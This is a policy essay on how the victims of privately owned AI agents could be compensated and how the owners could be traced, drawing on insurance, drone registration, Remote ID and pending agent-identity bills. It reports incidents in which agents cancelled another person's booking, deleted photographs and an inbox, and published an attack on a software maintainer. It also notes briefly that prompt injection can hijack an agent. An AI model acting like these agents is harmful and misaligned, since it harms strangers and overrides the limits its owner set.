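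Many drivers ignore the law. The latest national estimate, from the Insurance Research Council's *Uninsured and Underinsured Motorists*, is that 15.4% of drivers were uninsured in 2023, up from 11.8% in 2019. The share jumped in 2020, when the pandemic began. In 2023 it ranged from 5.7% in Maine to 28.2% in Mississippi. Another 18.0% of drivers were underinsured, meaning that their policies were too small to cover the injuries they caused. The council estimates the uninsured share by comparing claims for injuries caused by uninsured drivers with claims for injuries caused by insured ones.

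Governments and insurers have also set up ways to compensate the victims of uninsured drivers. Some American states require drivers to buy cover for injuries caused by uninsured drivers, and some have a public fund. In Britain the Motor Insurers' Bureau, a not-for-profit body funded by a levy on insurers, compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. Careful drivers end up paying for this protection through their premiums.

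A fund for victims of unknown drivers has to guard against fraud, since anyone can dent their own car and blame a stranger who drove off. The UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau generally pays for property damage by an unidentified vehicle only if somebody was also significantly injured. Fraud would be harder to prevent in a fund for victims of unknown agents, because the harm is seldom physical and a fraudster could easily stage an attack with their own agent.

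Britain has also changed who pays first when a car causes an accident while driving itself. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first, without proof that a driver was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim deals with one company that can pay, and the insurer and manufacturer, who can afford experts, settle the technical dispute later.

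This is the most attractive part of the vehicle precedent for agents. The cousin whose photographs an agent deleted could claim from the owner's insurer, which could then investigate whether one of three model providers was at fault. But the Act lets an insurer recover its payment from a policyholder who makes forbidden changes to the car's software. Car owners normally leave the software alone, but OpenClaw owners are supposed to write instructions and add skills, so an insurer would have to decide which changes were ordinary use and which were tampering.

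### Did compulsory insurance make drivers careless?

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, tested Shavell's warning about moral hazard on American drivers. They used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998, when many states adopted compulsory insurance. They treated the new laws as an instrument, a source of change in the number of insured drivers that should have no other effect on deaths. Simply comparing places with many and few insured drivers would be misleading, since a rise in accidents might itself persuade people to buy insurance. They controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and factors such as income and unemployment. For this part of the study, they excluded states and years with no-fault systems, which limit the right to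 sue after an accident.

The compulsory insurance laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Each one-point fall in that share led to about 2% more road deaths, so a typical law would increase deaths by roughly 5%. Cohen and Dehejia attribute this to newly insured drivers taking less care.

The evidence for a rise in total deaths is weaker than that figure suggests. Cohen and Dehejia found no significant change in their main comparison when they measured the laws' effect on deaths directly. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured offset some of the harm by driving more carefully, because they were now breaking the law. If the laws did change those drivers' behaviour, the laws are an imperfect instrument for measuring the effect of insurance, although Cohen and Dehejia argue that this would make their estimate too low. The estimate was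 also no longer statistically significant when they used only the four years around each law, which removed two-thirds of the data. They do not conclude that compulsory insurance is a mistake, because it compensates victims who would otherwise get less or nothing.

Insurance could create a worse moral hazard for owners of agents than for drivers. An insured driver still has a strong reason to avoid a crash, which might kill them. The owner of an agent that defames a stranger is in no physical danger and may not even notice the defamation.

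### What insurers exclude and sell

Until recently, few insurance policies mentioned AI. A policy that neither includes nor excludes AI may still pay for harm caused by an agent, and insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent, so insurers had neither measured the risk nor charged for it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which benefits if insurers take agents seriously, but the co-authors include people at established insurers such as QBE and Generali.

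Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, introduced an "absolute" exclusion for its policies covering company directors and professional mistakes, which rules out claims that involve any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG and Great American also sought regulators' permission for exclusions. ISO, whose standard wording many American insurers use, published optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which took effect in January 2026. One version applies only to the part of the policy that covers wrongs such as defamation. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack and must now decide how those definitions apply to AI agents.

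Other companies sell the cover that these exclusions remove:

- AIUC combines a safety standard, independent tests that try to make an agent fail, and liability insurance at a price that reflects how safe the system is, as Fortune (2025) reported at its launch.
- Corgi, an insurer that concentrates on startups, offers an AI liability extension to its policies, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Corgi Launches AI Liability Insurance* (2026).
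- Harbor, a San Francisco startup, has raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes this as a plan, so it is too early to judge how well it works.

Cowbell's policy, launched in November 2026, comes closest to serving small owners. It covers small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents to act on their behalf, for their own losses and for claims by other people. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists the events that trigger it, including an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval, exposing data, or producing inaccurate or unsafe output. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) presents the policy as a response to the spread of the ISO exclusions.

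Cowbell sells the policy through wholesale brokers on a "non-admitted" basis, which means that state regulators have not approved it in the usual way. If a non-admitted insurer fails, state guarantee funds generally do not pay its claims. Some of the triggers assume that the business has set limits for its agent. An owner who never required approval for anything cannot claim on the ground that the agent acted without it, though the trigger for unsafe output might still apply.

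None of these products is for a hobbyist, but one new policy is for households that own a physical robot. O'Hanlon reports in *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage* (2026) that the insurer Tokio Marine HCC and the broker Adrian Flux are launching what they call Britain's first household policy for domestic humanoid robots. It covers theft, damage, malfunctions and liability, according to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026). No insurer appears to sell an equivalent for a private person whose agent is only software.

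Such a person may have some silent cover under ordinary home insurance. American home policies usually cover liability for injuries and damage to physical property, and exclude business activities. They probably wouldn't pay for a cancelled reservation or deleted files. Defamation cover is usually an optional extra, so an owner like MJ Rathbun's would have had to buy it in advance, and the insurer might still dispute the claim.

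### Would compulsory insurance work for agents?

A car insurer can set a price because it has records of millions of accidents and this year's cars and drivers are much like last year's. Insurers have no comparable history for agents. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Li concludes that thin records and unpredictable behaviour make the risk difficult to price.

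Trout and colleagues add that any claims history would soon be out of date, since the length of task that agents can complete alone was doubling about every four months. They propose that insurers test each agent before covering it and use the results in place of past claims, adjusted for the agent's safeguards and the kind of work it does. That is reasonable for a bank, but if a hobbyist's expected claims are $50 a year, an insurer cannot spend $2,000 on testing one agent. It would have to price standard setups instead, with a discount for a particular model, an active sandbox and a rule that the agent must ask before taking irreversible steps. The owner could change all of these the next day, so the insurer would need to check them automatically.

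Insurance also depends on customers not all having accidents at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $1,000 loss, and charges each owner $10 a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $1 million a year and almost never more than $1.1 million. Now suppose all the agents use one model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a bad update makes every one of them cause the loss. The average is still $1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in a year with a bad update. Splitting the agents equally between three unrelated models would reduce the loss from one bad update to about $33 million, which is still over thirty times the yearly premiums.

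Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so the concern is realistic. That figure mainly describes businesses. OpenClaw owners can choose from many models, but popular ones would create the same risk. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at a model provider. This protects insurers but removes cover when thousands of people need it. A law making insurance compulsory would have to forbid that exclusion, at least against victims, and let insurers reclaim the money from the provider, as the British rule for self-driving cars does. Insurers would probably also need government support for the largest losses.

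Enforcement may be the weakest point of the analogy. A car has a number plate and a registered keeper, and police can take an uninsured one off the road. At the end of Cohen and Dehejia's study period, 35 American states required insurers to report lapsed policies to the authorities. States that checked insurance when a vehicle was registered reduced the uninsured share by a further 1.7 percentage points. Even with these measures, about one in seven American drivers is uninsured. Some drivers break these laws by accident. A quarter of British drivers aged 18 to 24 did not know that insurance was compulsory, according to MIB's *New research shows young drivers most likely to be accidentally uninsured*.

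Unlike vehicles, agents have no general register and no licence plates. An insurer could tell the model provider when a policy lapsed, and the provider could suspend the account, but this would not work for an owner who runs a downloaded model at home. An owner who hides their identity, as Rathbun's did, is unlikely to buy a policy in their own name. Compulsory insurance would therefore mostly reach owners a victim could already find.

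Compulsory insurance could also exclude people with little money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that both kinds of rule can keep people with few assets out of an activity even when their participation would be worthwhile. The NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, notes that some drivers go without insurance because they cannot afford it. In the example of the $100,000 harm, an owner with $10,000 would have to spend half of that money on the premium even after doing the checking. Few private agents are likely to be that dangerous, but a minimum charge to cover an insurer's paperwork could still exceed what an agent run as a hobby is worth to its owner.

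It would be cheaper to include basic cover in the price of a model subscription, much as ride-hailing companies insure their drivers during trips. At $1 a month, a million subscribers would provide $12 million a year for victims. Nobody would have to detect lapsed policies, since an owner who stopped paying would also lose the model. But careful and careless owners would pay the same, and Shavell expects care to decline when that happens. The insurer could reduce this effect by making the owner pay the first few hundred dollars of any claim, which most owners could afford but would prefer not to lose. Owners who run models at home would contribute nothing, so their victims would need a separate fund or have to rely on whatever the owner had.

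## Finding the owner: drone registration and agent identifiers

A right to damages is of little use to someone who cannot find out whose agent harmed them. Cars carry number plates so that their owners can be traced. Consumer drones are a closer precedent for AI agents, because hobbyists bought them in large numbers before any register existed and can fly them while out of sight.

The rules for drones combine several measures that are easy to confuse. Registration is a list of owners. Identification is a signal from the thing itself, such as the number on a plate. Authentication is proof that the signal is genuine, and number plates provide little of it, since a thief can move a plate from one car to another. Licensing is permission to operate, which an authority can refuse or withdraw. The victim of a hit-and-run needs both a plate on the car and a list that connects the plate with a name.

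### The American drone register

In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered owners of drones weighing between 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and 55 pounds to register online. Owners gave a name and address, paid $5 and received a number to mark on the drone. Hobbyists needed only one number for all their drones. Because the FAA expected heavy sales that Christmas, it skipped the usual public comment period. Nearly 300,000 owners registered in the first 30 days, while the FAA was refunding the fee.

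The lower weight limit came from a task force that estimated how often a falling drone would kill someone. It assumed one failure in every 100 flight hours, 0.0039 people per square metre (about 10,000 per square mile), a fifth of them outdoors and unprotected, and a drone that strikes an area of 0.02 square metres. It estimated a 30% chance that a blow from a 250-gram drone would be fatal. Multiplying these figures (0.01 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.3) gives about 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour, or fewer than one death in 20 million hours.

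The manufacturer DJI later released a drone that weighs 249 grams, which hobbyists can fly without registering. A similar threshold would be harder to set for agents, because the danger from an agent depends mostly on its permissions, which an owner can change in a minute.

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, challenged the rule and argued the case himself. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), a federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down for hobby aircraft. Congress had barred the FAA in 2012 from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", and the court thought the registration rule was plainly such a rule. The FAA offered refunds. Seven months after the ruling, Congress restored the rule in its annual defence act, and in 2018 it repealed the 2012 exemption and required hobbyists to take a safety test. The case, which did not involve privacy, showed that an agency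 needs clear authority from the legislature before it registers hobbyists. No American agency has that authority over people who run agents at home.

In mid-2025 the FAA's register held about 820,000 drones, slightly more than half of them commercial. The total does not measure compliance, because it leaves out drones whose owners ignored the registration rule. To measure compliance, someone would have to detect drones independently, for example by radar, and check how many had registered owners.

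### Remote ID

Nobody on the ground can read a number written on a drone in flight. The FAA therefore published a second rule in January 2021, which requires most registered drones to broadcast a radio signal called Remote ID. The signal contains an identifier, the time, and the drone's position, height and speed. It also gives the position of the pilot's controls, or the take-off point for an older drone fitted with an add-on module. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can receive the signal, but only the FAA can match the identifier to a registered owner, and it shares the match with police and security agencies. Owners had to comply from September 2023, though the FAA delayed enforcement for six months because modules were scarce.

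The rule added identification to registration, but it does not require a digital signature to authenticate the broadcast. Security researchers have used cheap radio equipment to broadcast identification signals for drones that did not exist. Licensing is separate from both registration and identification. Commercial pilots must pass an FAA exam, while hobbyists take a free online test.

In June 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how police used Remote ID. The police forces it interviewed knew little about the signal or how to use it in an investigation, and the FAA had done little to help them. Eight years after registration began, an officer who picked up a drone's identifier still had no quick way to find the owner's name. The FAA was building a system that would let officers look up owners, but it had no plan or timetable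 for releasing it.

A shop for racing drone parts and its owner, Tyler Brennan, argued that Remote ID amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant and violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. In *RaceDayQuads v. FAA* (2022), the same appeals court disagreed. It held that pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of a drone or its controls during a flight, because people nearly always fly drones in public. The court also relied on the fact that the rule does not give the public the owner's name or provide for storing the broadcasts for officials to search later. It left open the possibility that a pilot could sue over a particular misuse of the data.

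### How an agent identifier would work

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues (2024) proposed something like a number plate for AI. Each instance of a system, such as one chat session with Claude, would have an identifier linked to information that other people need. This could include the system's identity, safety certificates and past incidents, and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They think identifiers are most warranted for systems that can have a large effect on the world, such as by making financial transactions or contacting real people. This would be a more sensible threshold for agents than any equivalent of the 250-gram limit.

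In their scheme, the deployer, the company that offers the system to users, could issue the identifier. This works for a commercial assistant, but someone who runs OpenClaw at home is their own deployer. Owners who issue their own identifiers could put false details on them, so somebody else has to vouch for them.

South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues (2025) address this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Their design extends the technology behind "Sign in with Google" buttons and relies on digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which they keep secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature came from the private key and that nobody has changed the message since. Suppose that Andrew Bird's gym had accepted agents on these terms:

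1. Bird signs in with an identity provider, such as a bank or email company, which issues a signed token (a short digital document) confirming who he is.
2. A second token describes the agent, including its software and model.
3. Bird authorises a third token, the delegation. It refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, for example "book and cancel Andrew Bird's own classes until 30 April".
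4. The agent attaches the delegation to each request it sends to the gym.
5. The gym's software checks the signatures, the expiry date and whether Bird has revoked the delegation. It then compares the request with the permission and refuses anything outside it.

A request to cancel someone else's place would fail at the last step if the supplier had built in the check. It might not have, since the real booking software already failed to check whose reservation it was cancelling. The tokens would more reliably produce evidence, because the gym would hold a signed record connecting the cancellation to Bird.

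The identity provider could identify Bird to the gym by a code that only the provider can match to him, instead of by name. It could give every other service a different code, so that the gym and his restaurant could not combine their records of his habits.

Technical standards for parts of this are developing quickly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and received a new version in July 2026, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which lets agents communicate with one another. Companies can also buy products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID to keep track of their agents. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, is developing a way for bots to sign each request to a website. Such a signature proves who controls a key, but that could still be an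 anonymous person with a rented web address.

Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols leave a similar gap in the law. The protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. They propose an independent legal registry that ties every agent to at least one identified person or company, and want organisations to admit only registered agents. Their design is mainly for large organisations. A bank with 5,000 agents needs to know which department is responsible for each one, whereas a hobbyist with one agent already knows who owns it and may want to keep that private.

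### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would create a federal register of sorts. He released a discussion draft in June and introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 21 July as S. 5051, with no co-sponsors. It went to the Commerce Committee.

Its main purpose is to promote competition. Online platforms with more than 50 million American customers would have to let people use agents of their choice, through an interface built for agents. In return, whoever provides the agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The June draft expressly counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers. An American running OpenClaw on a home computer would therefore have to register before using it with such an interface, and would have the same duties as a company, such as keeping real-time records of what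 the agent does.

Owners could register by vouching for themselves (self-attestation), and the FTC or a certification body would have 180 days to evaluate each entry. If a million hobbyists signed up, few evaluations could be thorough. The FTC could remove a provider from the register if its agent broke the rules, and a platform could refuse agents whose provider had not registered. The draft also protects small owners from arbitrary exclusion. A platform that rejects an agent for failing its security standards must explain why and allow time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days), and the owner can appeal to the FTC.

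CyberScoop reported that the draft would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The registration provisions are less specific and leave the terms to the FTC. Another section would require the national standards institute, NIST, to find or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration, and for credentials that a user can limit and revoke. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* notes that the prerequisites for the scheme are not yet in place.

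The bill would do little for a stranger, because the agent owes its duties to its user and the records go to the user on request. Law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not decide who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. It also does not cover agents that control a person's own browser and appear to the platform as that person, which is how many private agents work. Gyms would fall below the bill's threshold of 50 million customers.

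The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from September 2026, also seeks national standards for identifying agents. But according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the bill concerns agents inside government and corporate networks.

### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) would require software that visits websites to identify itself, but it would not create a register. Its definition of a bot explicitly includes AI agents. A "stealth bot" is one that does not disclose its identity and purpose beforehand, in particular by failing to send an accurate user-agent string. A user-agent string is a line of text, sent with every request to a website, that names the program making the request.

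The bill prohibits using a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden a website's technical or commercial operation. It separately prohibits intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI, whether or not the disguise burdens the site. The FTC could seek up to $53,000 for each violation, and state attorneys general could also sue. The bill makes no exception for individuals.

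Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Brown's *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (2026) reports that it was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee in late September. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version on 18 November. News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026) counts 131 supporting organisations, many of them publishers who want to know which AI companies are copying their articles.

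For someone harmed by a private agent, the bill has two weaknesses. First, user-agent strings are not authenticated, so anyone can enter whatever they like. Second, even an accurate string might contain only "OpenClaw 2.0", which would be the same for every owner. MJ Rathbun did not pretend to be human, and Scott Shambaugh knew it was an OpenClaw agent, but he still could not find its owner.

The New York State Assembly's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) covers only software that visits news sites, and would require disclosure of the company behind the software, not the person running it. But it would also let a publisher, before suing anyone, subpoena a service provider such as an internet access company to identify an alleged violator. Internet companies can often match a connection to a paying customer, so a subpoena might lead to someone running an agent at home, even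 if the agent did not identify itself. TollBit (2026), which helps publishers charge AI bots, reported on 3 August that the bill had passed the legislature and was waiting for the governor's signature.

### Would compulsory registration lead to the owner?

A legislature could go beyond these bills and require every private owner to register and every agent to carry an identifier. This would help victims only if owners complied, the identifiers stayed attached to the right agents, and finding an owner led to some remedy.

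The drone register suggests that many hobbyists will comply if registration is cheap and easy, but those who comply are likely to be the more careful owners. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 agents are registered. One in ten registered agents harms someone in a given year, compared with one in two unregistered agents, whose owners are more reckless. That makes 80 incidents from registered agents and 100 from unregistered ones, so the register covers 80% of the agents but only 44% of the incidents. A gap like this will appear whenever the people who avoid registering also take less care.

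Regulators can do more to enforce identification rules for drones than for agents, because most people buy drones ready-made. The Remote ID rule works largely through manufacturers, who have to build in the transmitter. A similar rule for agents would require model providers or companies that sell agent software to build in an identifier, but an OpenClaw owner could remove it by deleting a few lines of code. A drone also has to be near its pilot and leaves wreckage when it crashes, whereas an owner can run an agent on a server in another country and erase it.

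Services could give honest owners a reason to register by refusing agents without identifiers, as Blycha and colleagues want. But a dishonest owner's agent could avoid the rule by posing as a person. Brown describes techniques that already make bots look human, such as sending an ordinary browser's user-agent string and connecting through home internet addresses. To exclude such agents, a service would have to make every visitor prove that they are human, which would mostly burden people who have no agent.

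Signed credentials protect well against forgery but less well against the misuse of real credentials. A thief who copies an owner's private key can sign as the owner. An attacker who hijacks an agent with hidden instructions doesn't need the key, because the agent presents valid credentials while following the attacker's instructions. Short expiry dates and narrow permissions limit the damage, and a key stored in a security chip is much harder to copy. A false identification can still cause further harm by leading an angry victim to an innocent person.

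Copying also makes it unclear what should have a number. If an owner starts 50 copies of an agent on Monday and deletes them on Tuesday, a register of individual agents would be out of date within a day. The FAA gives each hobbyist one number for all their drones, and this approach suits agents better. Each copy could carry the owner's number and its own temporary credential, so that a service could block one copy without blocking the others.

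In the invented example, suppose that a quarter of the 80 incidents from registered agents involve a missing, stolen or misused identifier. In the other 60, the identifier leads to the right owner. If half of those owners can pay, or will at least stop the agent and correct the harm, registration helps in 30 of the 180 incidents, about 17%. Registration might still be worth having if it costs little, but its supporters should not expect it to work as well as number plates do for cars.

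Registration would have added little in the gym case, where the stranger mainly needed someone to tell them what had happened. Shambaugh had a serious complaint but didn't know whom to sue, so an identifier could have helped him a great deal, but Rathbun's owner would have been unlikely to register voluntarily. Shambaugh could also have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub, the host or a model provider to disclose any information it had about the owner. A register would mainly be faster and cheaper than such orders. Rules that make platforms verify their own sellers and customers could supply some of the same information.

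### Privacy and anonymous speech

A public list of owners would also expose people who have done nothing wrong. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator got her address from California's vehicle records. Congress restricted access to such records in 1994. Online identity checks carry a similar risk. From 2007 South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one company's sites, and the following year the country's Constitutional Court struck down the requirement.

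The *RaceDayQuads* decision offers only limited support for identifying agents, because the court considered short flights in the open air, while a private agent may read its owner's email, look up symptoms and contact a lawyer. If the agent carried the same number everywhere, the services it visited could combine their records into a detailed account of the owner's life. The FAA's rule allows a temporary identifier that changes with each flight, and the separate codes in a delegation scheme would serve the same purpose for agents.

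Some useful work also depends on concealment. Brown gives the example of a researcher who sends automated requests from different places to find out whether a shop charges some customers more. If every request announced the experiment, the shop could change its behaviour. Journalists and security researchers have the same problem. In *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Daly and Noble (2026) accept that aggressive bots can slow down websites or take them offline, but oppose unmasking all bots in response. Their objection is strong against a duty to disclose one's purpose in advance to the website under investigation, but weaker against a sealed register, from which the website's operator learns nothing unless something goes wrong.

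American law protects anonymous speech as well. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and a person who publishes political essays through an agent could reasonably claim similar protection. But anonymity has never been a defence to defamation. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set out a test for unmasking an anonymous writer. The plaintiff must try to notify the writer, identify the statements complained of and produce evidence for the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case against the writer's right to speak anonymously.

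The New York bill is much less protective. A court clerk "shall" issue the subpoena at a publisher's request, and the bill does not require evidence first. Eighteen civil society groups, including EFF, objected in a letter to the governor that publishers could unmask people "without any showing of misconduct or actual injury". They are right. A publisher could use the power against a critic who was archiving its articles, and the bill gives the critic no notice or chance to object before the provider hands over their name.

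A pseudonymous register with the *Dendrite* safeguards would be a better compromise. The agent would present a code, an identity provider would hold the owner's name, and a judge would open the record only after seeing evidence of harm. Codes could be required only for agents that spend money, publish or contact strangers, much as Chan and colleagues suggest, and not for those that only read web pages. Separate providers would be safer than a single government database, because a thief who broke into one provider would not get everybody's details.

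A court order costs far more than a place in a pilates class, so most victims of small harms would never ask for one. The identity provider could help them more cheaply by forwarding complaints. A victim would enter the agent's code and describe what happened, and the provider would send the complaint to the owner without revealing the owner's name. This way, Shambaugh could have written to Rathbun's owner on the day of the attack, if the owner had registered.

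## Who monitors privately owned agents

A complaint can reach an owner only after the agent has harmed somebody. Preventing the harm or stopping it early requires someone to watch the agent. A large firm has staff for this. A small owner's agent sends its work through several companies that each see part of it, but usually nobody is responsible for looking for harm to strangers.

### What each party can see

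The owner can see more of what an agent does than anyone else. If the agent software keeps logs, they show the owner's instructions, the model's replies and every command the software carried out. But many people choose OpenClaw so that they don't have to watch the agent. According to Asghar (2026), in *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy*, one of the software's main attractions is that a user can send an instruction from a messaging app and leave the agent to carry it out.

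Owners also give agents more access than they intend. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) identifies 521 weaknesses from Reddit posts by OpenClaw users and problem reports on GitHub. The largest group (35.3%) involved access, such as control panels open to the internet or permissions that were too broad. These figures come from people who noticed a problem and wrote about it, so they don't show how common such weaknesses are among all owners.

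The model provider sees every request that the software sends to its model and every reply. These can reveal much about the owner's private life, because the software sends the model the emails and web pages it is working on. The provider also keeps an account for the customer, usually with a payment card. But if the owner buys access through a reseller, the provider may know only the reseller.

Sometimes the owner doesn't know who provides the agent's model. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes Ox Alpha, a model that appeared on the reseller OpenRouter in August 2026, free and without a company's name. It also cites an audit of unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models, in which 45.83% of the checks on a model's identity failed.

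A host knows which customer rents a machine, how busy the machine is and which addresses it contacts. Encryption hides most of what the agent sends and receives. A host could in principle read the machine's disk, but customers would reasonably object if it did so routinely.

A service can monitor what an agent does on it. The gym's booking system, for example, could have detected that Andrew Bird's account was cancelling another customer's place. But according to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent's request often passes through several programs, and each encrypted connection identifies only the two programs at its ends. Services later in the chain therefore can't tell who made the original request.

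Outside researchers can scan the internet for agents whose owners have left the control panel publicly reachable. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the security company Censys, describes a search for web pages with the panel's title. The number found rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week, by 31 January 2026. Most still required a password-like token for access. At least 30% appeared to run on Alibaba's cloud service, though Censys warns that its view may be skewed.

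Later counts vary widely. Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that SecurityScorecard had found more than 135,000 by 12 February. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a Censys count of 63,070 on 31 March and describes a sharp fall since February. But *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March, about eight times the Censys count. The Censys figure is the safer minimum because each machine it counted responded to a probe that day.

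These scans don't show what an agent is doing. They also miss owners who follow the project's advice and connect through an encrypted tunnel, and many who run an agent on a laptop at home. The scans are mainly useful for giving hosts a list of customers to warn.

### Who could have noticed MJ Rathbun

MJ Rathbun's owner switched between models from several providers and never explained how the work was divided among them. If provider A's model read Scott Shambaugh's rejection of the code, B's looked up his earlier work on Matplotlib, and C's wrote the attack, each provider would have seen something customers ask for every day: A a routine discussion of code, B background research, and C a request for an angry blog post.

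Switching between models may have hidden less than this suggests. Agent software normally sends the standing instructions and recent history with each request, so the company whose model wrote the post probably received the SOUL.md file and Shambaugh's comments. It would have missed some of what happened while other models were in use, including some of the owner's messages telling the agent to answer people itself. Even with the full history, an automatic check might have classified the post as ordinary opinion writing.

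GitHub saw more of the agent's conduct than any model provider did. The Shamblog notes that the agent used GitHub's command-line tool for its code, comments and blog. GitHub could therefore have connected a rejected change with a post attacking the person who rejected it, although it couldn't see the agent's instructions. A service is often in a better position than a model provider to notice harm to its own users, and it can still do so if the owner changes models.

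### Can owners follow the official advice?

After the gym case, ASD advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and not to give them broad access or authority to make decisions. It also recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what an agent does, particularly when it deals with outside services or other users.

An owner who followed all of this advice would probably have prevented either of the 2026 incidents. But the advice on approval is hard to follow with an agent that works in the background. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and takes ten actions each time would take 480 actions a day. Approving them at 15 seconds each would take two hours, which may be more time than the agent saves. Most people would soon start approving without reading. If the software asked only before actions that affect others or can't be undone, and there were six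 of these a day, approving them would take a minute and a half.

The software would have to recognise those actions and describe them properly. Bird's agent might have asked for permission to "cancel reservation 4471", and he would have had no way of knowing that the reservation was someone else's. The rule also has to be built into the software. Summer Yue, the Meta director whose inbox an OpenClaw agent deleted, had told the agent to confirm before acting. By her account, the inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to save space and dropped her instruction.

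The advice on low-risk tasks and narrow access is easier to follow, since it mostly requires decisions at the start. But it also rules out much of what people want an agent for, such as answering email, which requires access to sensitive information.

### Insurance for each phase of an Uber trip

Ride-hailing drivers and holiday landlords have posed a similar problem for regulators. There are too many of them to inspect one by one, but most find their customers through a few companies, so legislatures have made those companies insure, check or report on the drivers and landlords.

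On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver in San Francisco hit and killed six-year-old Sophia Liu on a pedestrian crossing. He told the police that he was looking for a passenger on the app. California's regulator required transportation network companies (TNCs) to have $1 million of insurance while drivers were "providing TNC services", but had not defined the phrase. Uber refused to pay because he had no passenger. Kelly (2014) explains in *Chapter 389* that most personal car policies exclude paid driving, so a victim could get nothing from either insurer.

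California closed the gap in 2014 by dividing a driver's work into phases. Once a driver logs in, insurance must cover $50,000 for each injured person, $100,000 for each accident and $30,000 for property, with another $200,000 in reserve. The $1 million requirement begins when the driver accepts a passenger. Uber now insures its drivers across the United States in much the same way. It provides no cover while the app is off, limited cover while the driver waits, and $1 million from the drive to the pick-up until the trip ends.

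This works because the app records when a driver logs in and accepts a trip. An agent also has phases. It may be off, waking on a schedule to look for work, or carrying out a request its owner has just sent. A company that insured only direct requests would leave the same gap Uber left, because nobody had asked the agent to send the email at three in the morning. Cover should start when the owner switches the agent on.

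Legislatures can be slow to revisit such rules. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis (2025), no bill had revisited the state's 2014 insurance requirements until that year.

### Registration enforced by rental platforms

New York City's Local Law 18 requires people who let out rooms in their homes for less than 30 days to register. Older rules already limited who could do this, but landlords widely ignored them. The law made booking companies such as Airbnb check for a registration before processing a booking. According to Skift's *New York City Has Approved Only 257 Short-Term Rental Registrations* (2023), the companies must also send the city monthly reports and can be fined $1,500 for each unlawful booking. The city had approved 257 registrations just before enforcement began on 5 September 2023.

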